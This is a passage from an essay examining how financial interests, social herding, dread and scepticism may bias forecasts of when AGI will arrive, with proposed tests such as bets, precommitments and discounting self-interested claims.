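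### Money, friends and the promise of abundance

Company leaders have an obvious reason to predict that AGI will arrive soon. Marcus argues in *Promises are cheap* that technology executives face no penalty for making bold predictions. He attributes Tesla's share price, which was nearly 400 times its earnings per share, to Musk's mastery of hype.

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI is a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the people promoting it. In a leaked agreement, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender add that promises of AGI help companies attract investment and resist regulation, including through a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

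This is good evidence of a motive for sales talk, but a speaker can promote a forecast without believing it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that technology companies have sold the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. That could happen, but executives can make the same public forecast whether or not they believe it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made forecasts that show how hard it is to infer a forecaster's motive from the date he gives. In January 2026 he objected to turning AGI into a "marketing term" and said it was five to ten years away. A few months later he said 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasts the two forecasts and sides with the more cautious January one. Hassabis may have been responding to new results or to commercial pressure.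 The change may also be small, since 2031 fits both forecasts.

Independent forecasters have less to sell, but many share a social circle. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor who predicted no AGI by 2030 described the people promoting short timelines as a subculture that is insular and intolerant of disagreement, and whose members encourage one another to predict AGI ever sooner. The contributor also thought talk of AGI sounded like prophecies of a new age.

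Herding makes agreement less informative even when everyone is honest. Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 20 forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 1.9 independent forecasts. Twenty people who read the same charts and discuss them with each other may therefore provide only about as much evidence as two who work separately. But this calculation does not show whether their shared date is too early or too late. Kokotajlo, for instance, assumed slower growth in coding uplift out of deference to his colleagues, which made his forecast later.

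The promise of abundance could also give people a personal reason to want AGI. Hanna and Bender cite Hassabis's suggestion that AI could help eliminate all diseases within five to ten years, and they compare such hopes to faith in a "robot god". Someone who is old or ill would have an especially strong reason to hope he is right. Armstrong and Sotala checked older predictions for a related pattern, in which people expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found almost no sign of it.

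### Forecasters who fear what they predict

Many people with short timelines don't want their forecasts to come true. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80%. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He now wants AI companies to slow down. A simple wish for AGI is therefore a poor explanation of his forecast.

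Alexander also argues that company leaders don't warn of danger merely to promote their products. Dario Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the technology industry. This is strong evidence that his concern began without a commercial motive, but it does little to explain why he now gives early dates. People can fear AGI without expecting it soon. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, over half the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, yet the median date for HLMI was 2042.

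If Engelmann and colleagues' results carry over to long-range forecasts, dread of AGI should tend to make people predict dates that are too late. That is a big assumption, because the participants were judging patterns on a screen and waiting a few seconds for a shock. Some people also expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment, which would make their predicted dates earlier.

Other motives could bias a fearful forecaster towards early dates. Someone who wants governments to restrain AI has a reason to make the danger seem urgent. A person known for predicting AGI in 2027 may gain status if events start to match the prediction. Someone who has given up a career over a forecast may also find it painful to conclude that there was no hurry. So although Kokotajlo's sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, it does much less to show that his forecast is right.

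In 2025 the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. These revisions are evidence against a rigid commitment to early dates, but the forecasters could still be biased in how far they move the dates each time.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity, even though many of them wanted to slow the companies down. This may be true, but a forecast can benefit a company even if the forecaster didn't make it for that reason.

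The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that AI will transform the world within a few years, but he thinks it would be wrong to dismiss these forecasters as charlatans. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he notes that they include well-informed people outside the AI companies, some with impressive forecasting records, and that their arguments draw on real trends. He knows of no decisive argument against their view, and he thinks the best objections concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. If he is right, critics can't settle the dispute by attacking the forecasters' characters.

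### The sceptics' motives

Sceptics can have motives too. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, the philosopher Josh May argues that AI threatens the status of intellectuals and artists because it may make their skills cheap and abundant. Many also dislike the technology companies, particularly since several chief executives aligned themselves with Donald Trump. May thinks the resulting anger and anxiety lead people to accept bad arguments against AI. He uses Williams's phrase "a marketplace of rationalizations" to describe an industry in which writers get attention by telling people what they already want to believe.

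Engelmann and colleagues' experiments make this explanation somewhat more plausible, since people who dread losing their work might avoid seeing evidence that AI can do it. Public critics can also become committed to a position. Marcus traces his doubts about how neural networks handle unfamiliar cases to his 1998 analysis, and Hanna and Bender have written a book called *The AI Con*. Marcus, Hanna and Bender all have something to lose if AGI arrives soon, as Kokotajlo does if it doesn't.

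But none of this shows that their arguments are wrong. May's account needs the same kind of evidence as Metz's charge. To support it, researchers would have to show that people judge AI less capable because they feel threatened by it, not because they have noticed real failures while using it.

Not all financial interests favour early dates or warnings. Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried about AI destroying humanity. LeCun also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. An executive whose company is pursuing a different technology can benefit from that doubt, just as one who sells language models can benefit from confidence in them.

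### How to test for bias

Comparing forecasters with different financial interests is one way to look for bias. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, while most other groups expected too little progress. This is consistent with money encouraging early forecasts, but leaders often predict when their own companies will finish something, and people in many fields underestimate how long their own projects will take. Leaders also know about unreleased models. The comparison would be more convincing if everyone answered the same questions and if it included people who had seen the same private results but had no shares in the company.

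Researchers could also check whether individuals' forecasts change when their incentives do. Kokotajlo still gave early dates for AGI after leaving OpenAI, so his job there probably wasn't the main reason for them. But one person's case can't support a general conclusion, and he now has a new incentive because he leads an organisation known for its forecasts of imminent AGI.

If forecasters' errors repeatedly fall on the same side, their method is probably flawed, but wishful thinking need not be the cause. Krizan and Windschitl left out studies that showed only excessive optimism, because poor information can produce it too. Recent errors in forecasting AI test scores have mostly been underestimates. Williams recalls that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school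 students, by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Such errors are evidence against the idea that everyone exaggerates AI progress, but they don't show whether the people who predict the earliest AGI dates do, because those people mostly made different forecasts.

Tappin and colleagues' experiment suggests a better test, because it separated what people wanted from what they already believed. Researchers could record a forecaster's date for AGI, present evidence of surprisingly fast or slow AI progress, and then ask for a new date. Kokotajlo expects AGI soon but dreads it, so wishful thinking would make him respond more strongly to signs of slow progress, while attachment to his existing forecast would make him respond more strongly to signs of fast progress. For someone who both wants and expects AGI soon, the two biases would have the same effect.

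The history of the *AI 2027* model shows why people should check welcome and unwelcome results equally carefully. Outside critics found mistakes that had made its predicted date too early. The forecasters might have found these mistakes themselves if the date had surprised them, though it is just as likely that they simply overlooked them.

Bets can help separate belief from sales talk. In August 2026, after his similar forecast for 2025 had failed, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he offered to bet Musk $1 million on each forecast and got no reply. Musk's silence is only weak evidence of insincerity, because a million dollars means little to him and he may ignore such offers anyway.

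People who expect AGI to kill them can't collect on an ordinary bet, but they could take the money first. Suppose a sceptic pays a forecaster $1,000 now, and the forecaster has to repay a larger sum if AGI hasn't arrived by an agreed date. If the forecaster thinks money will be worthless after AGI and puts its probability by that date at p, the bet is worth taking as long as the repayment is below:

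$1,000 / (1 − p)

The limit is $2,000 at a probability of 50% and $5,000 at 80%. The calculation ignores interest and the risk that the forecaster can't pay. Accepting such a bet would be good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere wishful thinker would accept it too. In a study by Massey and colleagues, football fans remained biased even though inaccurate predictions reduced their earnings.

Rules fixed in advance leave less room for bias. Forecasters can state which measure they will use, what threshold counts as AGI and which results would lead them to forecast a later date. They can also choose a model's inputs before seeing its output, as the AI Futures Project tried to do. Sceptics should make similar commitments, so that they can't dismiss each achievement after AI reaches it. At the end of 2024 Marcus put ten challenges for AI to the policy researcher Miles Brundage, including some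 that ordinary people could meet and others that only exceptional people could. A public list like that makes it harder for either side to change the standard later.

### Public arguments and private evidence

Showing that a forecaster has a motive does not refute an argument based on public evidence. METR's time horizons would be just as accurate if everyone at METR wanted AGI, and critics who suspect bias can look for its effects in the choice of tasks, the timings or the fitted curve. Witkin did this, and his specific objections are more useful than guesses about METR's hopes. A known motive is still a good reason to check judgement calls especially carefully.

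Motives matter much more when readers have to take someone's word for the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has sharply accelerated a company's research, and then the company says that it has. How far the reader should change this estimate depends on how often the company would say so if it were false:

| Source | Chance of claiming it if true | Chance of claiming it if false | Reader's new estimate |
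|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the answer | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Gains from the claim | 90% | 45% | 46% |

The percentages are invented, but they show how the same statement can deserve much less trust when the speaker benefits from it. Even without lying, a company might publish its most impressive results and keep the disappointing ones private, or its researchers might stop looking for mistakes once they liked the answer.

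By the same reasoning, a claim that hurts the speaker deserves more trust. When OpenAI reports that its agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempt alone, it has little obvious reason to exaggerate the failures. Anthropic's staff have reasons to overstate how productive AI makes them, and outsiders can't check their estimates. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress deserves more weight, because METR is independent of the company and examined the data itself. But Anthropic kept much of that evidence from the public, so the estimate still deserves less confidence than a measurement readers could repeat.
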